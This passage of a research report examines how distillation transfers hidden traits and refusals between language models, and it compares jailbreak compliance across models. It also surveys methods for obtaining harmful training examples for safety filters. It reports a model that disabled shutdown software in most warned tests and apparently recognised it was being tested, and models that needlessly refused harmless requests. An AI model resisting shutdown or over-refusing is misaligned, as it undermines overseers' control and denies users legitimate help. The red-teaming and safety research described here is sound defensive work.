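The intended animal gained more than every alternative in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 of 16 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 of 16 with 100,000. Small datasets often transmitted a vaguer preference, so a teacher that favoured tigers could produce a student that favoured lions.

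A larger dataset usually means longer training, which might have explained the result. Dong and colleagues therefore kept the training at 60,000 rows and varied only the number of distinct examples. More distinct examples still gave a stronger effect.

The experiment closest to safety used a teacher with a hidden instruction to be evil. It too wrote only numbers. The students then answered 300 open questions, and three AI judges and five people rated the answers:

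| Training examples | Unsafe, according to AI judges | Unsafe, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked how to make money quickly, the control suggested selling unused belongings, while the student trained on 10,000 examples suggested scamming or stealing. But the students were about as likely as before to open their replies to plainly harmful requests with a refusal such as "Sorry", so a test that only counts refusals would have missed the large change in their judgement.

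More training data doesn't always strengthen the effect. On Dong's preference scale, the average effect for animals was 9.6 with 40,000 examples and 10.0 with 80,000, so it had nearly levelled off. When the teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead of bare numbers, the preference still passed to the students, but going from 1,000 to 4,000 solutions made almost no difference. When the teacher wrote ordinary answers to instructions, the preference grew from 2.4 to 3.3 over the same range.

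The way the student is trained also matters. With 40,000 examples, giving low-rank training four times as much capacity to change the model cut the effect from 9.6 to 1.7. When Dong and colleagues trained all the weights on ordinary written answers, the preference did transfer, and it grew with the amount of data. With 60,000 examples, dropping the first token in each example where the teacher departed from the base model reduced the effect only from 8.5 to 7.1. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding about such tokens, because the later ones were kept.

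Dong and colleagues also tested whether a teacher's identity transfers to a student from another model family. They told a Qwen teacher that it was Claude, GPT, Llama, Mistral or Qwen, removed these names from its output, and trained a Gemma model on the result. With enough data, the student ranked the teacher's assigned identity above the others in all five cases, though Claude and GPT required 100,000 examples. Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude could therefore, in principle, have come from text that never mentions Claude. That text would still have to come from a model that identifies as Claude, and the many Claude conversations online remain a simpler explanation. Preferences for animals and plants transferred between families more weakly and less predictably.

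Extending these curves to millions of exchanges would be guesswork, because the training data came from one teacher with one artificial trait, while real rollouts cover many subjects and may come from several models. When Dong and colleagues gave a teacher two traits, the traits competed, and the one mentioned second stayed weak until the dataset was large. A developer who checks a small sample of the data before a big training run could therefore miss a trait that shows up only in the full dataset.

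### When refusals do transfer

Refusals transfer more reliably through on-policy distillation than through SFT on the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses, and the training program uses the teacher's probabilities to adjust the student. The student therefore learns from contexts created by its own outputs, which SFT on the teacher's text doesn't cover.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, trained a Qwen3 1.7B student this way from a Qwen3 8B teacher, using 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They compared two ways of scoring the student. Token-level training, which compares the two models' next-token probabilities separately at each point in the response, moved the student closer to its teacher by increasing its refusals of harmful requests and reducing its refusals of harmless ones. Sequence-level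 training, which compares the models' probabilities for whole responses, produced a student that refused almost everything, although the teacher refused only 17.5 percent of the harmless requests.

The mathematics explains this odd result. Strauss and colleagues prove that sequence-level training pushes the student towards a distorted version of its teacher, whose probability for the next token v is proportional to

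π(v) · exp(−K(v))

Here π(v) is the real teacher's probability for the token, and K(v) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher over all possible continuations after it. A token gets a bonus when the two models make similar predictions about what follows it. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models make similar predictions about how to finish one. Helpful answers can continue in many ways, so the predictions can differ much more.

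An invented example shows how strong the distortion can be. Suppose the teacher would begin a refusal with probability 0.175 and an answer with probability 0.825, and that K is 0.5 after the start of a refusal and 10 after the start of an answer. Multiplying each probability by e^(−K) gives about 0.106 for refusing and 0.00004 for answering, so training pushes the student towards refusing more than 99.9 percent of the time. The disagreement about answers should shrink as the student improves, and a perfectly trained student would match the real teacher under either method. The student in the experiment didn't reach that point, and neither did a Gemma student with a Gemma teacher.

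A student can learn refusals even from a teacher that refuses far too much. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered the teacher's internal state so that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then distilled its safety into students from four base models with a targeted form of on-policy distillation. None of the students picked up the excessive refusals.

Covert collectors can't readily use on-policy distillation, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and a commercial service mostly returns finished text of its own. The method suits a developer who is distilling its own model or an open-weight one. A collector with only the teacher's text can keep the refusals in the dataset, but Zhang's student models didn't always acquire a teacher's safety by learning to copy its responses to harmful prompts.

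### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have compared the refusals of a student trained on a teacher's jailbroken answers with those of a student trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers. Researchers therefore have to infer from experiments on other questions how circumvention itself affects a student's safety.

The closest work is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained open-weight models on answers that a safeguarded model gave without being jailbroken. In hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40 percent of the capability gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading model. The study measured the students' capabilities and used no jailbroken answers for comparison.

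The experiments on fine-tuning suggest what the missing study might find. Harmful data removed most of a model's refusals in *RefusalGuard*, while harmless data removed between almost none and most of them. A student trained only on jailbroken answers would therefore probably refuse less than one trained on ordinary answers. In a realistic mixture the difference could be small, because 94,000 ordinary records might already have removed many of the refusals. Jailbroken answers may also differ from the harmful examples researchers normally use. Some keep the teacher's warnings or contain mistakes, and a student could learn either.

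The experiment proposed earlier for measuring the jailbreak tax on training data could answer this too. It would train one student on jailbroken answers and another on a helpful-only model's answers. The experimenter would need to count refusals as well as correct answers, and add a third student trained on ordinary answers. The difference between the first two students would show the effect of the jailbreak, and that between the second and third the effect of the forbidden subjects. A fourth student, trained on its own answers to the ordinary requests, would show how much fine-tuning itself erodes refusals. The tests should include open questions like Dong's, since counting refusals alone can miss a change in judgement.

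Most of the disclosed campaigns targeted hidden reasoning, so it matters at least as much to compare a student trained on the teacher's exact reasoning with one trained on summaries. The reasoning may include the teacher's deliberation about whether to help, and training on it might make a student more careful, or less careful if the reasoning comes only from tasks the teacher did not refuse. OpenAI already has both kinds of student, but press accounts of its study report only their capability. Testing both on a standard set of harmful requests would be a small addition.

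## Safety tests of released models

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test how often these models comply with harmful requests. If distillation from a safeguarded teacher makes a student less safe, the accused developers' models should comply more often than American ones. Some comply far more often, but others refuse about as often as American models, and one model resists jailbreaks fairly well.

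### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found the largest gap between models. NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compares three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8 percent. The announcement doesn't give rates without the jailbreak or explain how CAISI graded the responses.

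CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 did not cover harmful requests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, covers them again and compares Zhipu's model with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus. CAISI gave each model 30 requests for help with hacking, all with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tried them first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other AI models judged whether each response complied fully, and CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each response contained.

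GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, even under the jailbreak, which tended to make its responses less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

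Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The assessment can't show whether K3 or the American models have better safeguards, because it gives no refusal rate and the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability.

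### Independent tests

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a safety organisation, sent DeepSeek V4 Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request but complied with 98 to 100 percent of requests under jailbreaks. When jailbroken, it kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The researchers don't explain in their account how they graded the responses.

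*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with and without five kinds of jailbreak. Its basic harm categories include crime, self-harm, hate and privacy violations. Claude models did best overall, with DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. Gemini and Llama models resisted attacks less consistently. The researchers work mainly at Chinese state institutions, so they may have as much interest in a good result for DeepSeek as CAISI has in a bad one.

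*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the developers of a family of open models, tests how agents respond to malicious tasks. Despite its name, K2-Horizon is not a Kimi model, and its developer is not among the accused. The paper counts full refusals of 194 direct requests and of 20 tasks that used a jailbreak. The table treats any other response in that test as compliance, which makes the compliance rates look somewhat high.

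| Model | Tester | Harmful requests | Complied, no jailbreak | Complied, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | NIST | Overtly malicious | Not given | 94% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Malicious hacking | A low percentage | A low percentage |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Struppek and colleagues | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, terrorism | 0% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Tong and colleagues | General harms | 0.33% | 9.60% |
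| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | Tong and colleagues | General harms | 11.67% | 45.33% |
| Kimi K2 | Tong and colleagues | General harms | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| GLM-5.2 | *K2-Horizon* | Malicious agent tasks | 28.4% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | *K2-Horizon* | Malicious agent tasks | 30.4% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | *K2-Horizon* | Malicious agent tasks | 41.2% | 70% |
| K2-Horizon | *K2-Horizon* | Malicious agent tasks | 41.8% | 75% |

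The rates vary as much between tests as between developers. Among the DeepSeek models, compliance under a jailbreak ranges from 9.6 to 100 percent. The testers used different jailbreaks, so the higher rate for V4 Pro doesn't mean DeepSeek's models became easier to jailbreak after V3.2.

Under the theory set out earlier, a student model can lose its refusals because a collector deleted them from the training data. Such a model should comply with direct harmful requests as well as jailbreaks. V4 Pro refused every direct request, so either the data never had that effect or DeepSeek trained the model to refuse afterwards. Its weak resistance to jailbreaks may mean only that DeepSeek put less work into this than Anthropic or OpenAI did.

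Older Chinese and American models look much alike on a broad set of harms. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts in four languages, with a simple jailbreak added to half of the prompts. GPT-5.4-mini graded each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both averaged 0.60. Kimi K2 (0.58) scored about the same as GPT-4o (0.57), and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.52) about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.53). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored much higher than all of these, at 0.89. Mistral Large, whose French developer isn't among the accused, had the lowest score of the 14, at 0.17.

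Scores differ widely by subject, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.27 on weapons, against 0.65 for Qwen3 and 0.71 for Kimi K2. Scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on the English prompts of an earlier edition, well above GPT-4o's 0.58, but its score fell to 0.62 on the new English prompts, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Kimi K2 may have learned to recognise the older style of prompt.

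Tests of deception and similar behaviour rank the models even less neatly. In *DeepSight* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking had the best overall score of 14 models, 74.9 percent, just ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but it did worst on manipulation. Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air was in the bottom group with 62.1 percent.

### Other causes of a high compliance rate

Part of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from filters. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. A harmful answer that got past the model's training could therefore still be blocked for Opus, but not for GLM-5.2. In Naphade's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so those scores don't measure how either model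 would have responded. In a small audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research likewise warns that some of the refusal figures partly measure the hosting provider's behaviour.

Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one is a reasonable way to judge how dangerous a release is. As UK AISI points out, anyone can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model and run it where nobody can monitor it. CAISI therefore treats its results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. However, the comparison is misleading as evidence of how training on a teacher's outputs changed the student.

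Missing filters don't explain everything, however. Struppek and colleagues reached V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service and still got almost complete compliance under jailbreaks. The 2025 evaluation could have helped isolate the effect of open weights, because one of its American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran model weights itself, which would make the gpt-oss and DeepSeek results comparable. But NIST's announcement gives a single figure for the American models. If gpt-oss alone came close to 8 percent, open weights would account for little of the gap.

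Developers also differ in how they train models to refuse. DeepSeek's V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale have the same architecture and size, but Speciale gave harmful answers 35 times as often as V3.2 when tested without a jailbreak. DeepSeek had optimised Speciale for long reasoning, and Tong and colleagues think improving its reasoning made it less safe, though they can't rule out that DeepSeek gave it less safety training. Whatever the cause, two models from one developer can differ this much, so a difference between two developers' models is weak evidence that one of the developers distilled a competitor's model.

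Outsiders know little about the safety training itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count doesn't show that Chinese companies test less than American ones.

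Nobody outside the companies knows how much of each model's training data came from a teacher model, so researchers can't rank the models by that share or check whether those with more teacher data comply more often. The timing of the 2025 result also makes it hard to use. NIST published it ten months before the largest campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, so that campaign can't explain why R1-0528 was easy to jailbreak. American agencies allege earlier collection but don't say how much.

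Small differences between models can come from the grading alone. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) had several automatic graders and human labellers judge the same responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to one type of jailbreak. The human labellers found almost no difference, judging 4.2 percent of Llama 2's responses harmful and 5.0 percent of Llama 3's. One automatic grader put the rates at 4.4 and 1.9 percent and another at 3.5 and 7.7, so the two disagreed about which model was safer. The second grader had counted many refusals as successes, mostly when the request involved bombs or other weapons. Errors of this size can't explain a gap of 94 percent against 8, but they could easily reorder the middle of Naphade's ranking.

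### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. To isolate the effect of teacher data, a developer would take the checkpoint from just before the model trained on that data and train two copies of it. One would train on the teacher's outputs, and the other, the control, on the same number of examples of the same tasks, written by the model itself or by people.

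Let c₀ be the share of harmful requests that the original checkpoint complies with, c_T the share after training on the teacher's outputs, and c_C the share for the control. Then

c_T − c₀ = (c_T − c_C) + (c_C − c₀)

When a model is trained on a teacher's outputs, the change in its compliance with harmful requests combines the effect of those outputs with the effect of further training on any examples of that kind. A control model trained on similar examples from another source helps separate the two, which matters because even harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals in the laboratory. Suppose that compliance rises from 10 to 30 percent with the teacher's data and from 10 to 24 percent in the control. Someone who compared only the checkpoints before and after training would attribute all 20 percentage points to the teacher's data, when it caused 6.

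The developer would train a third copy with ordinary teacher outputs in place of everything it got by circumventing content controls, which would show whether circumvention made the student less safe. It should then give all three copies the same safety training and test them again, because a large difference at the checkpoint might disappear before release. It should run the tests without filters, both with and without jailbreaks, and repeat the training to see how much the rates vary by chance.

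Published checkpoints allow only a rough version of this. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three models before and after instruction training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The base version of Qwen refused 97.5 percent, Llama's refused 47.5 percent, and that of Mistral's Ministral refused 29.5 percent. All three refused more after instruction training. The base models' refusals may come from safety-oriented pretraining data, or from refusals by other companies' chatbots that ended up in the pretraining data. A published base model may therefore already have been trained on teacher data.

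Comparing successive releases is a cruder substitute, because a developer changes many things between them. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* covers 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaved more safely than earlier V4 models in several of them. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it still disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but this fell to 2 percent when it was told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

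Zhipu's releases come closest to a before-and-after comparison for an alleged campaign. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the collection that Anthropic attributes to the company took place in June and July, before the release of GLM-5.3. Most of that data would have come too late for GLM-5.2 but could have been used to train GLM-5.3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer of a competing model, tested both on five categories of harmful request. GLM-5.2 refused or changed course an average of 64 percent of the time and GLM-5.3 76 percent, with an increase in every category. One would expect a decrease if the collected data had made the model less likely to refuse, but Zhipu may have added enough safety training to hide any such effect, and GLM-5.2 may also have learned from earlier Claude outputs.

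## How safety researchers obtain harmful examples with permission

Safety training of the kind Zhipu may have given GLM-5.3 requires examples of harmful requests. A model learns to refuse from these examples, so they have to resemble what people with bad intentions would really type. Training a filter that reads answers also requires harmful answers, because the filter learns to tell harmful text from harmless text by seeing many examples of both. Most models that could write convincing harmful answers refuse to.

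Defenders therefore run into the same content controls as collectors. How much this hinders them depends on what they are building. For refusal training, harmful requests are usually enough, because the model should learn to refuse them. Building a filter that screens answers requires someone to produce harmful answers, and the obvious candidate is a developer with a model that doesn't refuse.

### A developer's helpful-only model

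Anthropic used a helpful-only model to make training data for its filters, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a constitution, a list of rules about what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals. The helpful-only model then wrote requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.

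Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so the team used another language model to find and remove accidental refusals. Any refusals left among the harmful answers would have taught the filter to block refusals. People who collect training data from stronger models also remove refusals, but for a different purpose. The team also translated and reworded the examples, disguised some of them as jailbreaks, and added harmless exchanges from outside contractors. None of the harmless exchanges came from its customers' conversations.

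Sharma and colleagues describe a check for refusals but not for scientific mistakes. Such mistakes matter little for a filter, because an incorrect weapon recipe reads much like a correct one and the filter should block both.

A filter trained this way to block chemical weapons content raised the share of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts that failed from 14 to over 95 percent. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

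*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, keeps the method for producing the data but changes the filter. The older system evaluated answers separately from the requests that prompted them, and some jailbreaks exploited this, so the new one evaluates the two together. To save money, a probe (a tiny classifier that reads the guarded model's internal state) screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger filter.

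In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 500 exchanges per million (0.05 percent), while the older one had added about 3,800 refusals per million. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1 percent to the computing required. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single jailbreak that produced answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Since the method for making the training data stayed the same, the first version's weaknesses seem to have come more from its design than from its training examples.

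If Anthropic had collected harmful answers by jailbreaking its ordinary models, the answers would have been lower in quality. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 that had worked against the older filters. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. These relative drops, called jailbreak taxes, were 56 and 34 percent. A helpful-only model avoids this loss. It also answers requests that no known jailbreak works for, so developers can train the filter on those too.

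### Open collections of harmful requests

Few researchers outside the large developers have a helpful-only model as strong as the models they want to protect, so many start from collections that other researchers have published. WildJailbreak, one of the largest, contains about 262,000 request-response pairs. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere released it in 2024 with *WildTeaming at Scale*.

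Language models wrote nearly all of the collection. They composed plain harmful requests and then disguised versions of them, using tactics the team had found in logs of real people's chatbot conversations. Automatic filters removed disguised requests that had drifted off topic or become harmless. The collection also contains harmless requests that look suspicious, so that a model trained on it doesn't learn to refuse anything containing an alarming word.

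WildJailbreak's responses to harmful requests are refusals, so it can help train a model to refuse or a filter to recognise harmful requests, but not a filter to recognise harmful answers. Some other collections, such as BeaverTails, include harmful answers. Those in BeaverTails came from a small early model, so they are probably a poor guide to what a current model would write.

Published collections also become less useful over time, because a developer who trains a model on one and then tests it on the same collection or a similar one may only measure the model's familiarity with that style of prompt. This may have happened with Kimi K2.

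### Commercial models that write only the requests

A model that won't explain how to commit a crime may still write the question a criminal would ask. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for requests of one or two sentences covering many kinds of wrongdoing, and told it not to supply solutions. They also ruled out real personal data and any sexual content involving minors. After removing duplicates, they had about 5,000 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones, which they published with their code.

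The PreSafe method builds on the finding that reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In one test, a small DeepSeek model failed to refuse 70.9 percent of harmful requests when it reasoned first, but only 3.1 percent with reasoning switched off. The model without reasoning can therefore serve as a safe teacher, and it only has to supply the decision to refuse or comply.

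A small text classifier learns to predict which requests the teacher refuses, then estimates how likely a refusal should be for each training request. During training, an extra layer in the reasoning model learns to predict this probability from the model's internal state before reasoning begins. At the same time, the model learns through SFT to refuse harmful requests immediately and answer harmless ones with its usual reasoning, so nobody has to write a harmful answer. The researchers discard the extra layer after training.

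On a standard test, the six models failed to refuse 2.9 to 7.1 percent of harmful requests, down from 26 to 67 percent. On 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, the share fell from 51 to 64 percent to 14 to 25 percent. The models refused 7 to 14 percent of 500 ordinary harmless requests, compared with 4 to 17 percent before. Needless refusals rose in four models and fell in the two Qwen models.

GPT-5's requests weren't enough on their own. When Chen and colleagues used only SFT, without the extra layer, the small DeepSeek model failed to refuse 53.6 percent of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 64.4 percent before training and 18.8 percent with the full method. The higher failure rate on WildJailbreak, even with the full method, may mean that short machine-written requests don't cover some of what real people try, or that WildJailbreak's prompts are harder.

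### Training on the model's own mistakes

Developers can also train a model to stop after it has begun to comply with a harmful request, which requires the beginnings of harmful answers. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets these from the model being trained. The researchers gave a small Llama or Qwen model 1,500 disguised harmful requests based on BeaverTails and cut off each response at a random point. GPT-5 then wrote a short passage that recognised the danger and proposed a safe direction, and the small model wrote a safe ending. The researchers trained the model on these transcripts and 500 ordinary ones with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning.

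The RL reward was 1 for a harmless final response and 0 for a harmful one. A model that paused to reflect gained an extra 0.3 if its response ended safely and lost 0.3 if it didn't, which discouraged empty reflection. On the type of attack used in training, the share of harmless responses rose from 10 to 92 percent for Llama and from 9 to 90 percent for Qwen. Both models also improved greatly on three related types of attack.

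GPT-5 seems replaceable, since Llama's result fell only from 92.3 to 90.9 percent when Ma and colleagues used the much older GPT-3.5 to write the corrections. The main results cover harmful prompts, mathematics and general knowledge, so they don't show whether the model began to refuse harmless requests.

#### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, do without an outside teacher altogether. They use the fact that many models refuse a harmful request in plain words but comply with a disguised version of it. The model that sees the plain request can therefore teach the same model when it sees the disguised one. Each round of training has these steps:

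1. Automated attacks search for disguised versions of known harmful requests that defeat the current model. The researchers leave out any request that the model already answers in plain form.
2. The researchers make two copies of the model. The student receives the disguised request and writes a response. The teacher, whose weights don't change, receives the plain request.
3. A judge model scores the student's response, and only harmful ones go into this part of the training.
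4. On-policy distillation then compares the two copies at every token of the student's response and moves the student towards the teacher.
5. The student also answers harmless prompts, and the same comparison with the teacher keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

The updated student then becomes the starting point for both copies in the next round.

The comparison at each token is a reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

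Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. It is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the response could either continue with the harmful instructions or turn back, that the student gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is about 1.76. If the student moved to 0.5 for each, it would fall to 0.51.

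Ordinary refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin. It can leave the model's behaviour undetermined once an attack has got it past the opening words. Here the student gets feedback in the middle of its own harmful answers. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a bound on how well this can work. Let r_S be the probability that the student, after writing some partial answer, will still go on to refuse, and r_T the same probability for the teacher. If K is the divergence between the two copies over everything that could follow, then

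|r_S − r_T| ≤ √(K/2).

If the teacher would turn back 90 percent of the time and K is 0.02, the student will turn back at least 80 percent of the time. Once K reaches 2, the bound allows any rate for the student. The bound is also no use if the teacher wouldn't turn back. In addition, the researchers minimise a loss that only approximates K.

#### SafeSteer

*SafeSteer*, the method whose students avoided their teacher's excessive refusals, also makes a teacher out of the model in training, but by changing its internal state instead of its prompt. The researchers ran the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and compared its internal states to find a direction associated with refusing. Adding this direction d to the state h at one layer,

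h* = h + d,

gave them a teacher that refused almost everything.

They then looked for the tokens that express a refusal. The teacher refused a set of harmless instructions several times each, and at every step they measured how much more probable each token was for the teacher than for the original model. They kept the 50 tokens that most often ranked near the top. When they looked only at the first token of each refusal, the list included words such as "Sorry". When they looked at the first seven, it also included words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which express a reason for refusing.

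Finally, the student wrote eight responses to each of 100 harmful requests from an open collection, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for those 50 tokens only. The loss didn't include the other tokens in the vocabulary, which probably explains much of why the student didn't learn to refuse harmless requests.

#### Safety and needless refusals

The table gives results for both methods. "Harmful answers" is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and "needless refusals" is the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

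| Method and model | Harmful answers, before | After | Needless refusals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Self-Distillation, Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 14% | 16% | 68% |
| Adversarial Self-Distillation, Llama 3 8B | 100% | 8% | 20% | 56% |
| SafeSteer, Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| SafeSteer, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SafeSteer, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
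| SafeSteer, Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The two methods faced very different tests, as the starting figures for Llama 3 8B show. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran several attacks on each of 100 requests and counted a request as a failure if any attack worked. SafeSteer's figure is an average over seven sets of harmful requests, with no search for an attack that works, so a low figure is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

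The tests of harmless requests also differ. SafeSteer used ordinary instructions, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Their models might refuse far fewer ordinary requests, but a model that refuses 68 percent of XSTest's questions would still frustrate many users. One of the models called stopping a program inappropriate and then explained how to do it.

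Standard tests of knowledge don't detect this problem. Qwen's score on a broad set of examination questions fell only from 78.9 to 78.2 percent. The harmless prompts in the training are essential. After one round without them, Llama complied with none of the XSTest requests, compared with 76 percent with them. The problem isn't unique to self-distillation. An existing defence based on fixed refusals also made the models refuse many of these requests, and it made Llama refuse slightly more of them than Adversarial Self-Distillation did.

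SafeSteer needs little safety data but has a limited effect on models that are already fairly safe. Llama 3 8B's improvement, from 3.8 to 3.5 percent, is too small to matter much. The method also works only on models that can already refuse, and the researchers tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Realism, cost and the danger of a leak

The sources differ in who wrote the material and what reached the public:

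| Case | Requests | Responses | Main check | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Helpful-only model | Helpful-only model | Accidental refusals | Constitution and method, with some details withheld |
| WildJailbreak | Language models, partly from real users' tactics | Language models, refusing the harmful requests | Whether requests were still harmful and on topic | Whole dataset, under conditions of use |
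| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 | The model in training, for harmless requests | Duplicates | Requests, with the code |
| Ma and colleagues | Open collection, disguised automatically | The model in training, with corrections by GPT-5 | Whether the response ended safely | Code and data |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Earlier test sets, disguised automatically | The model in training | Whether the response was harmful | Method and settings |
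| *SafeSteer* | Open collection | The model in training | None on individual responses | Method and settings |

A strong helpful-only model produces the most realistic examples of what a filter must catch, because its answers resemble those of the model the filter will guard. A model's own mistakes are the most realistic examples for repairing it, but researchers find only the mistakes that their chosen attacks bring out, and the search can take a lot of computing. For Llama, Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran about 228,000 attempts in each of seven rounds, while SafeSteer needed 100 requests and two graphics processors for its training.

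Permission is simplest for a developer using its own model. Open-weight models and open collections come with licences that anyone can read. Permission is less clear for commercial models, even when their output is harmless. OpenAI's exception for in-house classifiers might cover the small classifier in PreSafe, but it does not obviously cover the reasoning model. REFLECTOR trains Llama and Qwen directly on text written by GPT-5. This is distillation, even if its purpose is good, and it may need OpenAI's approval if such small models count as competitors.

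The danger of a leak depends mostly on the answers. A criminal could think of most harmful requests himself, although a list of working jailbreaks is more sensitive. The partial answers in REFLECTOR came from small models that anyone can download, so publishing them adds little to what people can already obtain.

A set of detailed answers about weapons from a strong helpful-only model would be far worse. Someone could read them for instructions or use them for SFT. The SFT would give a student the equivalent of the 5,000 recovered answers in the earlier example, without jailbreaks or the loss of accuracy they cause. Test materials can be hazardous too. To grade the answers that testers extract, Sharma and colleagues use marking schemes that list the details a harmful answer should contain, and these lists need the same protection as the answers.

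If a developer generates the data from a constitution, a written set of rules, it can publish the rules, delete the examples after training the filter on them, and generate new ones when the rules change. The helpful-only model then becomes the main thing to protect.

### Access for outside researchers

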